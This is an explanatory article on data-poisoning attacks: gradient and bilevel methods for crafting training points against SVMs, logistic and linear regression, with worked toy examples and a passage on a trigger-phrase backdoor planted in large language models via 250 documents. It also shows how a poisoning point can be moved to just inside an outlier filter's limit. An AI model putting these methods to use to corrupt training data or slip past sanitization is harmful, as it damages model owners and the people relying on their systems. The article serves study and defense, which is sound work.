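# Gradient and influence-function attacks on training data, and the outlier filters that catch them

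## How a few training points can change a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A model such as a spam filter has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the model's outputs match labeled examples as closely as possible. Anyone who can add or alter training examples can therefore influence the parameters. An example that an attacker adds or alters for this purpose is called a poisoning point.

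The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group poisoned a spam filter with spam messages that contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Each attack exploited the workings of one kind of detector. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced a more general method, which uses differentiation to compute the direction in which to move a poisoning point so that the trained model does worse. In sample runs on images of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

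Such attacks are possible because models learn from data that their owners did not make. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that many organizations lack the time and money to gather and label examples, so they take data from sources they do not control. The attacker seldom needs to break into anything. Biggio and colleagues give the example of malware detectors, which learn from samples collected by web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that invite attack). An adversary can send samples to these sources. For other systems, a new user account may be enough, according to Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. In a crude case that involved no mathematics, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with users, picked up offensive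 statements from them.

Much of the text used to train large language models comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase. They wrote those documents to a fixed recipe, without using gradients.

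### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers fix these matters in advance in a threat model. In the one that Koh and colleagues use, a defender starts with n clean points, an attacker adds εn poisoning points, and the defender trains on the mixture without knowing which points are poisoned. Koh and colleagues keep ε, the poisoning fraction, at 3% or less because real attackers may control only a small part of the data. The poisoning points must also be valid inputs. For example, scaled pixel brightness must lie between 0 and 1, and word counts must be whole numbers.

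Attackers who add training data cannot always choose its labels. Someone who uploads a file to a threat-intelligence platform chooses the file, but an outside process, such as antivirus signatures, may assign the label. NIST calls an attack under this restriction a clean-label attack and considers it a realistic threat model. The attacks of Biggio and colleagues and of Koh and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who also chooses the label.

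These attacks also assume that the attacker knows a lot. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean training set, the defender's training procedure and the test set used to measure the damage. They acknowledge that a real attacker might not know all of this, but argue that a defense should hold even against one who does. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) had already made this argument about the training procedure, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in computer security that a safeguard must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Knowledge of the training data is harder to justify, and Biggio and colleagues themselves call that assumption generally unrealistic. However, an attacker could draw a surrogate training set from the same source and use it to compute the attack.

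*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes between attackers who have perfect knowledge, those who lack only the test data, and those who have only the training data. In its experiments, existing attacks of the last kind are weak and often fail against deep neural networks. Error figures from full-knowledge experiments therefore describe conditions that favor the attacker. The possible damage could still be greater than those figures show, because the attacker's search may miss the worst set of points.

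### Indiscriminate and targeted attacks

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the average test error, while a targeted attack aims to raise the error on a few chosen inputs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) treats these as the ends of a continuum, running from an attacker who wants one specific spam email to pass as legitimate to one who wants any spam email to pass. Koh and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which an attacker wants a "fake news" classifier to accept every page from a certain domain.

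How easily a defender notices an attack depends partly on the attacker's goal. According to NIST, indiscriminate attacks usually degrade the model so much that the damage shows up in routine performance metrics such as accuracy. However, the defender needs clean data to measure the damage, and can do so only after training. A targeted attack can leave average accuracy almost unchanged, and NIST describes such attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. Backdoor attacks, like the gibberish trigger of Souly and colleagues, are similarly hard to notice, but they require the attacker both to plant a pattern in the training data and to put the same pattern into the input later.

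### The attacker's problem in one formula

Write D_c for the clean training points, D_p for the poisoning points and L for the average loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the correct labels. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

On the right, the defender trains as usual and obtains the parameters θ̂ that minimize the loss on the combined training data. On the left, the attacker chooses the poisoning points to make those parameters perform as badly as possible on the test data. This is a bilevel problem because one optimization problem sits inside another. Mei and Zhu treated this form in general terms in 2015, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still poses data poisoning this way.

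The formula contains two simplifications. An indiscriminate attacker wants to raise the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong, but that share stays constant under most small changes in the parameters and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Koh and colleagues therefore replace it with a continuous loss. They also assume that the defender discards no clean points.

The same formula can be used for indiscriminate and targeted attacks. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attack is indiscriminate if its effect is measured on points that represent the clean data as a whole, and targeted if it is measured on a specific subset. Cinà and colleagues describe a version for targeted attackers who want to stay unnoticed, which adds a second term to keep the loss on ordinary inputs low.

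Bilevel problems of this kind are in general intractable to solve exactly, so the attacker settles for improving the points step by step. Labels come in discrete classes and have no gradient; the attacker fixes the label of a poisoning point at the start and moves only its features, x. The difficulty is that x appears nowhere in the test loss. It acts only through the trained parameters, and the chain rule of calculus splits its effect accordingly:

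$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat\theta} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x}.$$

The first factor, the change in test loss per change in parameters, takes one trained model and one pass over the test set to compute. The second factor is the change in parameters per change in the training point. Gradient attacks compute it by calculating how the minimum of the training loss shifts when one training point shifts, without retraining for every feature. Nudging each pixel and retraining every time would be impractical, because a 28 × 28 image would need 784 extra trainings for a single step.

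### Twenty clean points and one poisoning point

The following invented example uses a model with a single parameter, so every quantity in the chain rule can be written on one line.

Least squares fits the line y = θx by choosing the θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between θx and y. The solution is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². For twenty clean training points, ten at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1), this is 20/20, so θ = 1 and the line passes through every point. If the test points lie at the same two places, each has squared error (1 − θ)². The average test loss L is therefore also (1 − θ)², which is zero at θ = 1.

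Now the attacker adds one poisoning point (x, −1), with the label fixed and x free. The two sums become 20 − x and 20 + x², and so

$$\theta = \frac{20 - x}{20 + x^2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dx} = \frac{-1 - 2x\theta}{20 + x^2}.$$

The denominator of the derivative is the curvature of the training loss (taken as half the sum of squares), which measures how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from its fitted value. The numerator measures how the poisoning point's pull on θ changes as the point moves. The same interpretation holds for models with many parameters, where the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, and division becomes multiplication by its inverse.

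Suppose the attacker starts by copying a clean point and flipping its label, which gives (1, −1). Training yields θ = 19/21, about 0.905. The first factor of the chain rule is −2(1 − θ), about −0.190, and the second is about −0.134. Their product is about 0.025, which is positive, so moving the point to the right raises the test loss. At x = 2 the product is 0.083, more than three times as large, so the loss initially rises faster as the point moves outward. The derivative at x = 2 predicts that moving the point to 2.1 will lower θ from 0.75 to 0.7333, and refitting the line gives the same value. The prediction becomes inaccurate over long distances, so the attacker has to recompute the derivative after each step.

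Repeated steps carry x to about 40.5, where the second factor reaches zero, and θ to about −0.01. Moving x further would not help, because the line that passes exactly through (x, −1) has slope −1/x and gets flatter as x grows. If the sign of the prediction decides between two classes, the slightly negative θ now puts every clean point in the wrong class. This one point outweighs the twenty clean ones because x is squared in the denominator.

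The result also depends on where the attacker starts the point. If it starts between −1 and 0, it ends at x ≈ −0.49, where the test loss is a negligible 0.00015. If it starts below −1, it moves left indefinitely, and θ decreases toward 0 without reaching it. Even in a problem this small, following the gradient can lead to a local maximum that is nearly useless to the attacker.

A defender who checks the inputs before training will remove a point at x = 40.5 when all the others lie at 1 or −1. A filter that drops every point with |x| above 2 is enough to return θ to 1. Removing anomalous training points is called data sanitization, and its success depends on how the filter measures anomalies. Suppose the filter instead drops the points with the largest residuals, where a residual is the distance between the model's prediction and the label. Under the poisoned model, the poisoning point has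 a residual of 0.5 and the clean points have residuals of about 1.01, so the filter would remove clean points first.

An attacker who knows the limit is 2 can replace the point with the nearest one the filter accepts, (2, −1). This is a projection onto the filter's feasible set, the set of points that pass. The new point gives θ = 18/24 = 0.75. The test loss is then 0.0625, about 6% of the loss the unfiltered point caused, and no clean point changes sides. The attacker can raise the loss by adding more copies of the new point. Five copies in total give θ = 10/40 = 0.25.

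| Poisoning points | θ | Test loss | Residual of a clean point | Residual of a poisoning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| one at (1, −1) | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 1.905 |
| one at (40.5, −1) | −0.012 | 1.025 | 1.012 | 0.5 |
| one at (2, −1) | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| five at (2, −1) | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With twenty clean points, a single poisoning point means ε = 5% and five copies mean 25%, far more than the 3% that Koh and colleagues allow, but the trend in the last two columns carries over to realistic cases. Going from one copy to five, the residual of the poisoning point falls from 2.5 to 1.5, because moving the fit toward five identical points lowers the total loss more than moving it toward one. The residual of a clean point rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The poisoning points still fit worst, so a filter on residuals could still find them, but the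 gap has shrunk from 2.25 to 0.75. With ten copies, θ is 0 and every point has a residual of 1.

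## Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012): following the gradient through a support vector machine

Before 2012, researchers could work out the best poisoning points from the detector's formula, because the detectors they attacked were simple. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, attacked SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Adding a word to a spam message does not change the score of any other word, so the most damaging message contains as many words as possible, and an English dictionary was a close enough approximation. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The number of messages understates the attacker's share of the data, because 204 dictionary messages,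 2% of the training messages, contained about seven times as many words as the whole original training set.

Similar reasoning also worked against anomaly detectors. One common kind averages past data and raises an alarm for anything farther than a fixed radius from that average. According to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, the best poisoning point lies exactly on that radius, in the direction of the input the attacker wants the detector to accept later. Each such point moves the average a little further in that direction. If the detector keeps all past data, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the average must move, as Nelson and Joseph had found in 2006. If it keeps only a fixed number of points, so that it can follow changes in normal traffic, the number needed grows only linearly. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection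 Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in network traffic. Adding an average of 10% extra traffic on the links along one route raised the share of denial-of-service attacks it missed from 4% to 24%.

A support vector machine (SVM) is harder to reason about in this way because training it means solving an optimization problem in which each training point's influence depends on where all the others lie. Biggio and colleagues found a way to differentiate through that problem.

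### The support vector machine and its three groups of points

An SVM separates two classes, labeled +1 and −1, by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, where the vector w and the number b (the bias) are the parameters. Many boundaries may separate the training points, and the SVM prefers one with a wide margin, the strip between f = −1 and f = +1. Points may violate the margin at a price. That price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero for a point outside the strip on the correct side and grows in proportion as the point moves into the strip and across the boundary. Training minimizes

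$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

A small w makes the strip wide, and the constant C sets how much violations cost relative to width.

At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. The weights αᵢ are the dual variables, which each lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained optimization problem, relate each point's weight to its position and so divide the training set into three groups.

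| Group | Weight α | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors | between 0 and C | exactly on the edge of the margin, y f(x) = 1 |
| Error support vectors | C | inside the margin or on the wrong side, y f(x) < 1 |
| Reserve points | 0 | outside the margin on the correct side, y f(x) > 1 |

Reserve points have no effect on the solution. A defender could delete them all and training would return the same boundary.

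### How the solution responds when one point moves

Biggio and colleagues call the class whose label the poisoning point carries the attacking class and the other one the attacked class. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set of clean points and adds up their hinge loss under the poisoned SVM. Write x_c for the poisoning point, k for a validation point and g_k for y_k f(x_k) − 1, which is negative when the validation point violates the margin. The objective is then

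$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max(0,\,-g_k), \qquad g_k = \sum_j Q_{kj}\alpha_j + y_k b - 1,$$

where Q_kj = y_k y_j x_k·x_j and j runs over the training points, including x_c.

A small movement of x_c changes g_k in three ways. It changes the product Q_kc directly, it changes the weights of the margin support vectors (written α_s), and it changes the bias:

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_c} = \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_c} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}.$$

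No other weights appear in the equation, because error support vectors keep a weight of C and reserve points keep a weight of 0 as long as they remain in their groups. The equation treats the poisoning point as an error support vector, which a mislabeled point usually is.

The attacker can compute the first term at once. The other two follow from the requirement that the SVM must still be at its optimum after the move. Every margin support vector must stay on the edge of the margin, so its g must remain zero, and Σ αᵢyᵢ must remain zero as well. Differentiating these conditions gives a system of linear equations:

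$$\begin{bmatrix}0 & y_s^\top\\ y_s & Q_{ss}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_c\\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has one row for each margin support vector and one for the bias, so it is usually much smaller than the training set, and the attacker solves the system without retraining. Call the matrix A. Substituting the solution into the objective gives the gradient:

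$$\nabla L = -\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} - \begin{bmatrix}y_k & Q_{ks}\end{bmatrix}A^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The first term in the parentheses is the direct effect of the poisoning point on the boundary. The second is how the margin support vectors adjust to counteract that effect. Only validation points with nonzero hinge loss enter the sum, because the loss of the others is flat at zero.

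The 2012 paper prints this formula without the leading minus sign, although its earlier equations imply one. Taken literally, the printed version gives a direction that decreases the attacker's objective instead of increasing it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a compact version with the correct sign.

The attack can get stuck because α_c is a factor in the gradient. If the attack point moves outside the margin on the side that matches its label, it becomes a reserve point and α_c falls to zero. The boundary then no longer depends on the point, so the whole gradient vanishes and the attacker has no direction to follow. Demontis and colleagues note that α_c is larger when the defender regularizes the SVM weakly by choosing a high C, so the same movement of the point does more damage.

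### Three clean points and one poisoning point

An invented example illustrates the formula, using two positive points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), one negative point at (−1, 0), and C = 1. The SVM trained on them has w = (1, 1) and b = 0, and all three points lie on the edge of the margin. The attacker adds a copy of (0, 1) with the label −1. Retraining gives w = (1, 0). The points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are margin support vectors with weight 0.5 each, while the clean point at (0, 1) and its mislabeled copy are error support vectors with weight 1 each.

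Moving the copy sideways has no effect, because the weights of the two margin support vectors change just enough to cancel it. Moving the copy upward tilts the boundary, because neither margin support vector has a vertical component to offset the change. The second component of w falls by the distance moved, and the hinge loss on the three clean points rises by the same amount.

| Height of the poisoning point | w | Hinge loss on the clean points | Weight of the poisoning point |
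|---|---|---|---|
| no poisoning point | (1, 1) | 0 | – |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.62 | (1, −0.62) | 1.62 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (1, −0.33) | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The gradient at a height of 1.5 correctly predicts a loss of 1.6 at a height of 1.6. It also predicts a loss of 2 at a height of 2, but retraining gives only 1.5. The prediction fails because, at a height of about 1.62, the boundary has tilted so far that the poisoning point reaches the edge of the margin and changes groups. After that, the point's weight shrinks as it moves away, and so does the loss.

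### Small steps

The gradient is therefore reliable only while no point changes groups. Biggio and colleagues took the underlying technique from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which uses it to add training points to an SVM one at a time without starting over. Cauwenberghs and Poggio calculate how far a new point's weight can rise from zero before some point changes groups. They raise the weight that far, update the groups and continue, which makes their result exact.

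The attack moves the point in an arbitrary direction, and the largest safe step is difficult to calculate. Biggio and colleagues leave that calculation to future work and take many small steps of fixed length. They also reject the usual alternative of trying several step lengths and keeping the best, because each trial of a long step would require computationally heavy retraining. Demontis and colleagues later used such a search, with up to 20 trials per step, and typically needed about a hundred steps.

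The procedure starts with a copy of a point from the attacked class, with its label flipped. This point usually lies well on the wrong side of the decision boundary for its new label, so it begins with a positive weight and is unlikely to become a reserve point soon. The algorithm retrains the SVM with the point included, computes the gradient of the validation loss, moves the point one step along it, and repeats until the loss barely changes. To place several poisoning points, Biggio and colleagues optimize them one after another.

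### Kernels, and a point that keeps moving outward

Many SVMs draw curved boundaries by replacing the product xᵢ·xⱼ with a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which equals the inner product of the two points after a transformation into a space with more dimensions. The SVM never needs to carry out the transformation. Earlier attacks on such models could construct poisoning points only in the transformed space, so the attacker still had to find a real input that mapped to the desired point. In the gradient above, x_c appears only through derivatives of the kernel, so the attacker can move the input itself.

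For the linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c is xᵢ. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γK(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c). The RBF derivative approaches zero when x_c is far from all other points, and a distant poisoning point has almost no influence on the boundary near the data. The linear derivative does not depend on x_c, so as long as the groups stay the same, the linear gradient is equally strong however far the point has moved.

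Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface for the linear kernel as unbounded, but strictly speaking it is bounded. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 gives a training objective of C per point, so the trained model's ‖w‖² can never exceed 2C times the number of training points, and the validation loss is bounded too. Still, the search may find no maximum near the data, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit the size of the poisoning point and stopped the algorithm when the point strayed too far from the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* builds the limit into the algorithm by requiring the features to stay within a box and ending any step that would leave the box at its edge. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later used the defender's own filter in place of such a box.

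Their first experiment compares the linear and RBF kernels on two classes of points in the plane, drawn from Gaussian distributions centered at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class has 25 training points and 500 validation points. The problem is small enough that they could retrain the SVM with the poisoning point at every location on a map and compare the attack's path with the full error surface. With the RBF kernel, the attack climbed to a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which happened to be the location with the highest classification error on the map. With the linear kernel, it moved to a corner of the box [−4, 4]² and stopped only because the box ended there.

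That corner is about 4.7 units, or six standard deviations, from the nearer class center, so the attack point is conspicuous even though the box limits how far out it can go. Fewer than one clean point in a hundred million would fall that far out.

### One point among a hundred digits

Biggio and colleagues then ran a more realistic test on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and they measured the final error on roughly 2,000 test images per digit.

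The attack changed the poisoning images in ways a person can interpret. It straightened the lower stroke of a 7 labeled 1 until it resembled a 1, made the lower part of a 9 rounder like an 8, and gave a 4 a ring of noise that suggested a 0. These images come from the sample runs in which a single point raised the error to 15–20%.

Each run also allows a comparison with a plain label flip, because the attack starts from a real image with the wrong label. The error at the first step reflects the flip alone, and any later change comes from following the gradient. Biggio and colleagues report that the final error was significantly higher than the error at the first step. However, a single run compares the attack with only one randomly chosen flip, and they acknowledge that the error varied a great deal between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets.

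The 2014 chapter explains that the headline figure comes from running the attack from five starting points for each digit pair and keeping the best result. A separate experiment averaged results over many random training sets, without restarts, and found that the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach an error of 15–20%. An attacker with full knowledge can also restart and choose the best point by its validation loss, so the single-point figure fairly represents what such an attacker can sometimes achieve. The averaged figure is a better guide to a single run of the algorithm, and the 4–6% it requires is above the 3% that Koh and colleagues treat as realistic.

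The small training set also helps the attacker. One image among 100 is already 1% of the data. Each image has 784 pixels, so a linear SVM has far more weights than training examples and can usually shift its boundary to fit one wrong label. With thousands of images, many more clean points would constrain the boundary and weaken the effect of the same poisoning point. The experiment does not show how quickly that effect would fade.

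Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, repeated the attack with 400 training images and 1,000 validation images for two of the digit pairs, 4 against 0 and 9 against 8. They compared it with a much simpler method that places mislabeled points where the attacked class is densest, without using the training set or retraining the SVM. The simpler method damaged the classifiers about as much as the gradient attack, and sometimes more when C was 100 instead of 1. It was also faster, generating 100 poisoning points for 4 against 0 with C = 1 in 11 seconds, while the gradient attack took 123.

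This result weakens the case for the gradient attack, because the simpler method puts its points in a different place. In a two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the validation loss is highest when the poisoning point lies far from the dense region, as in the Gaussian experiment of 2012. Yet a large number of typical but mislabeled points did comparable damage. The gradient may matter most when the attacker can add only one or two points. When poisoning points make up a fifth of the training set, the wrong labels alone may cause much of the damage. However, Cinà and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and left nonlinear ones to future work.

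### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who has only a surrogate training set must compute the gradient on a surrogate model, and the 2012 figures do not show how well that works. Demontis and colleagues derived that, to a first approximation and for steps of equal length, the surrogate attack raises the target's loss by the increase a full-knowledge attack would achieve, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, the attacker gets half the increase. Their experiments on digits, faces and Android malware supported the analysis, and simpler surrogate models typically worked better because their gradients depend less on the particular sample of training data.

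Biggio and colleagues note that, besides controlling the labels, the attacker must also turn the optimized features back into a real object. This is easy for images, whose features are the pixels. But an email's features may result from several processing steps that are hard to reverse, and the paper leaves that problem open.

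## Mei and Zhu (2015): the attack as two nested optimization problems

Biggio and colleagues' gradient depends on how an SVM sorts its training points into groups, so it applies only to SVMs. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) puts the attack in a form that covers any model whose training minimizes a suitably regular convex function, and works it out for the SVM, logistic regression and linear regression. Its attacker picks a model in advance and looks for a small change to the training data that makes training produce that model, rather than trying to raise the test loss as far as possible.

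### Risk and effort

Write D₀ for the original training data, D for the data after the attack and θ̂ for the parameters that the defender obtains from D. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{D\in\mathbb{D}}\; R_A(\hat\theta)+E_A(D,D_0)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\,O_L(D,\theta)\;\text{ subject to }\; g(\theta)\le 0,\; h(\theta)=0.$$

The right side describes ordinary training. O_L is the learner's objective, usually a loss plus a regularization term, and g and h express any constraints on the parameters. On the left, the attacker risk R_A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For an attacker with a target model θ*, it can be ½‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The attacker effort E_A measures how much the data have changed, for example as the sum of squared differences between old and new features, weighted by λ/2. The set 𝔻 contains the data sets the attacker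 can produce, such as all those differing from D₀ in at most B examples.

Maximizing the test loss is a special case in which the attacker takes the negative test loss as the risk, sets the effort to zero and lets 𝔻 contain the datasets formed by adding εn points to the clean data. Then only the number of points and the rules for valid inputs limit the attacker. An effort term allows the attacker to alter every example but penalizes large changes.

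An attack formulation can also put a hard limit on the attacker's effort. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which concerns intelligent transportation systems, caps the distance between the old and the new data. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) gives the attacker a total budget for changing the responses of real data points.

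Mei and Zhu justify the effort term by saying that the attacker wants to avoid detection, but their formula contains no detector. They assume that small changes are hard to notice, and the attacker has to decide what "small" means.

### A hostile teacher

The idea of a target model comes from machine teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines this as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. It is the reverse of machine learning, which starts with data and looks for a model.

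A teacher who knows the answer can teach it with very few examples. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 that separates negative from positive examples, with an error of at most 0.001. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher needs two, one just below the threshold and one just above it. The learner can also be a person. In a categorization experiment that Zhu describes, people who studied a computed training set scored 72.5% on a test, compared with 69.8% for people who studied random examples.

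A poisoning attacker, like a teacher, has to know how the learner learns. Suppose the attacker wants a learner that fits the line y = θx to learn θ = 1 from a single example at x = 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the example (1, 1) works. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λθ² to the squared error, so it learns θ = y/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the example (1, 1) produces θ ≈ 0.91, so the attacker has to use (1, 1.1) instead. If λ is actually 0.5, that example produces θ ≈ 0.73. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm in full, including the regularization constant, and they call this a strong assumption.

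An attacker can use a target model for an indiscriminate or a targeted attack, depending on which errors the model makes. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker often needs control over the learned model, because lowering an SVM's accuracy does not move its boundary to a particular place. Their example target is a classifier that mistakes trucks for bikes. The framework does not include a way to find a suitable target, so the attacker must find one separately. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later used fixed target parameters too, but required the poisoning points to pass a filter.

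### From two levels to one

To make the bilevel problem tractable, Mei and Zhu restrict it in two ways. The attacker may change only continuous quantities, such as features in classification or responses in regression, so the method does not cover attacks that change class labels. The learner's objective must also be convex and meet certain regularity conditions. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu used greedy algorithms, which build the attack one choice at a time, for a family of computationally hard attack problems.

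Under these restrictions, the KKT conditions hold exactly where the learner's objective is at its minimum. The attacker can therefore replace the training minimization with these conditions, which are equations and inequalities, and solve for the data and the parameters together in a single constrained problem. If the parameters are unconstrained, the only condition is that the gradient of the training objective equals zero, written f(D, θ) = 0.

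The condition also yields the derivative that the attacker needs. When the data change by a small amount dD, the parameters must change by whatever amount dθ keeps f at zero:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,d\theta+\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}\,dD=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial D}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}.$$

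This is the implicit function theorem. It requires only that f is continuously differentiable and that the matrix ∂f/∂θ has an inverse, so it works without an explicit formula for θ̂. Since f is the first derivative of the training objective, ∂f/∂θ is the second derivative, the Hessian. In the one-parameter example with twenty clean points, ∂f/∂θ is 20 + x² and ∂f/∂x is 1 + 2xθ, which gives the same dθ/dx as differentiating the formula for θ directly.

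The attack alternates between the two levels. The attacker trains the model on the current data, uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of risk plus effort, and moves the data one step against that gradient. If the step leads outside 𝔻, the attacker projects the data back to the nearest allowed data set. Then the attacker retrains the model.

Constraints on the parameters can make the method fail. Wang and colleagues give an example equivalent to a learner that picks the smallest θ satisfying θ ≥ x and θ ≥ −x. The solution is |x|, which has no derivative at zero. Wang and colleagues instead use one-sided derivatives, one for each direction the data can move.

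An SVM has the same difficulty when a training point changes groups. The KKT conditions require the product of a constraint and its multiplier to be zero. If both factors are zero, the corresponding row of the matrix is zero and the matrix has no inverse. This is the algebraic reason Biggio and colleagues' gradient is reliable only between group changes.

Mei and Zhu also simplify the SVM derivative by treating the weights αᵢ in w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ as constant. This leaves out how the weights of the margin support vectors adjust, which Biggio and colleagues include. The attacker retrains the SVM after every step, so the reported results still come from properly trained models, but the steps may follow a less effective direction than the full derivative would give.

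### The Hessian in logistic regression

Logistic regression has no groups of points, so the derivative is easier to follow. The model assigns the probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) to the correct label yᵢ of example i, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training minimizes −Σ log pᵢ + (μ/2)‖w‖², where μ sets the strength of the regularization. Leaving out the bias, as Mei and Zhu do in their derivatives, the condition for the minimum is

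$$f=-\sum_i(1-p_i)\,y_i x_i+\mu w=0.$$

Differentiating it with respect to w gives the Hessian, and differentiating it with respect to xᵢ completes the formula:

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top+\mu I, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_i}=H^{-1}\Big[(1-p_i)\,y_i I-p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i w^\top\Big].$$

Each example pulls w in the direction yᵢxᵢ with strength 1 − pᵢ, so examples that the model already fits well pull only weakly. The first term in the brackets describes how the direction of the pull changes when the example moves. The second describes how its strength changes, because moving the example also changes how well the model fits it. The inverse Hessian converts the change in pull into a change in the parameters. A large training set usually has a large Hessian, so the same change in one example moves w less. (The paper prints λ instead of μ in the Hessian and adds the gradient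 in the update step, but its own definitions call for μ and a minus sign.)

The Hessian always has an inverse here because the terms from the data cannot be negative, so vᵀHv is at least μ‖v‖² for any vector v. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, prove the equivalent statement for their version of the objective and conclude that each training set has exactly one best w. Every example also keeps some influence because pᵢ never reaches 1, whereas a poisoning point in an SVM can become a reserve point with no influence.

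The attacker also needs to solve only one linear system per step. A spam data set with 4,601 emails and 57 features has 262,257 adjustable numbers, but the matrix H is only 57 × 57. The attacker solves Hs = ŵ − w* for the vector s, then multiplies s by the bracketed term for each example to get the entire gradient of the risk.

A search that follows the gradient may stop at a local optimum, although Mei and Zhu call their attacks "optimal" in the paper's title. They state that the attack problem is convex in their SVM setting, which would rule this out. They make no such claim for logistic regression, and Costa and colleagues note that nobody certified that result as a global optimum. Reducing the two levels to one does not make the problem convex, because the attacker's unknown features multiply the learner's unknown weights. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models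 with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) obtain products of three unknowns. According to Costa and colleagues, that group could solve only toy examples to proven optimality.

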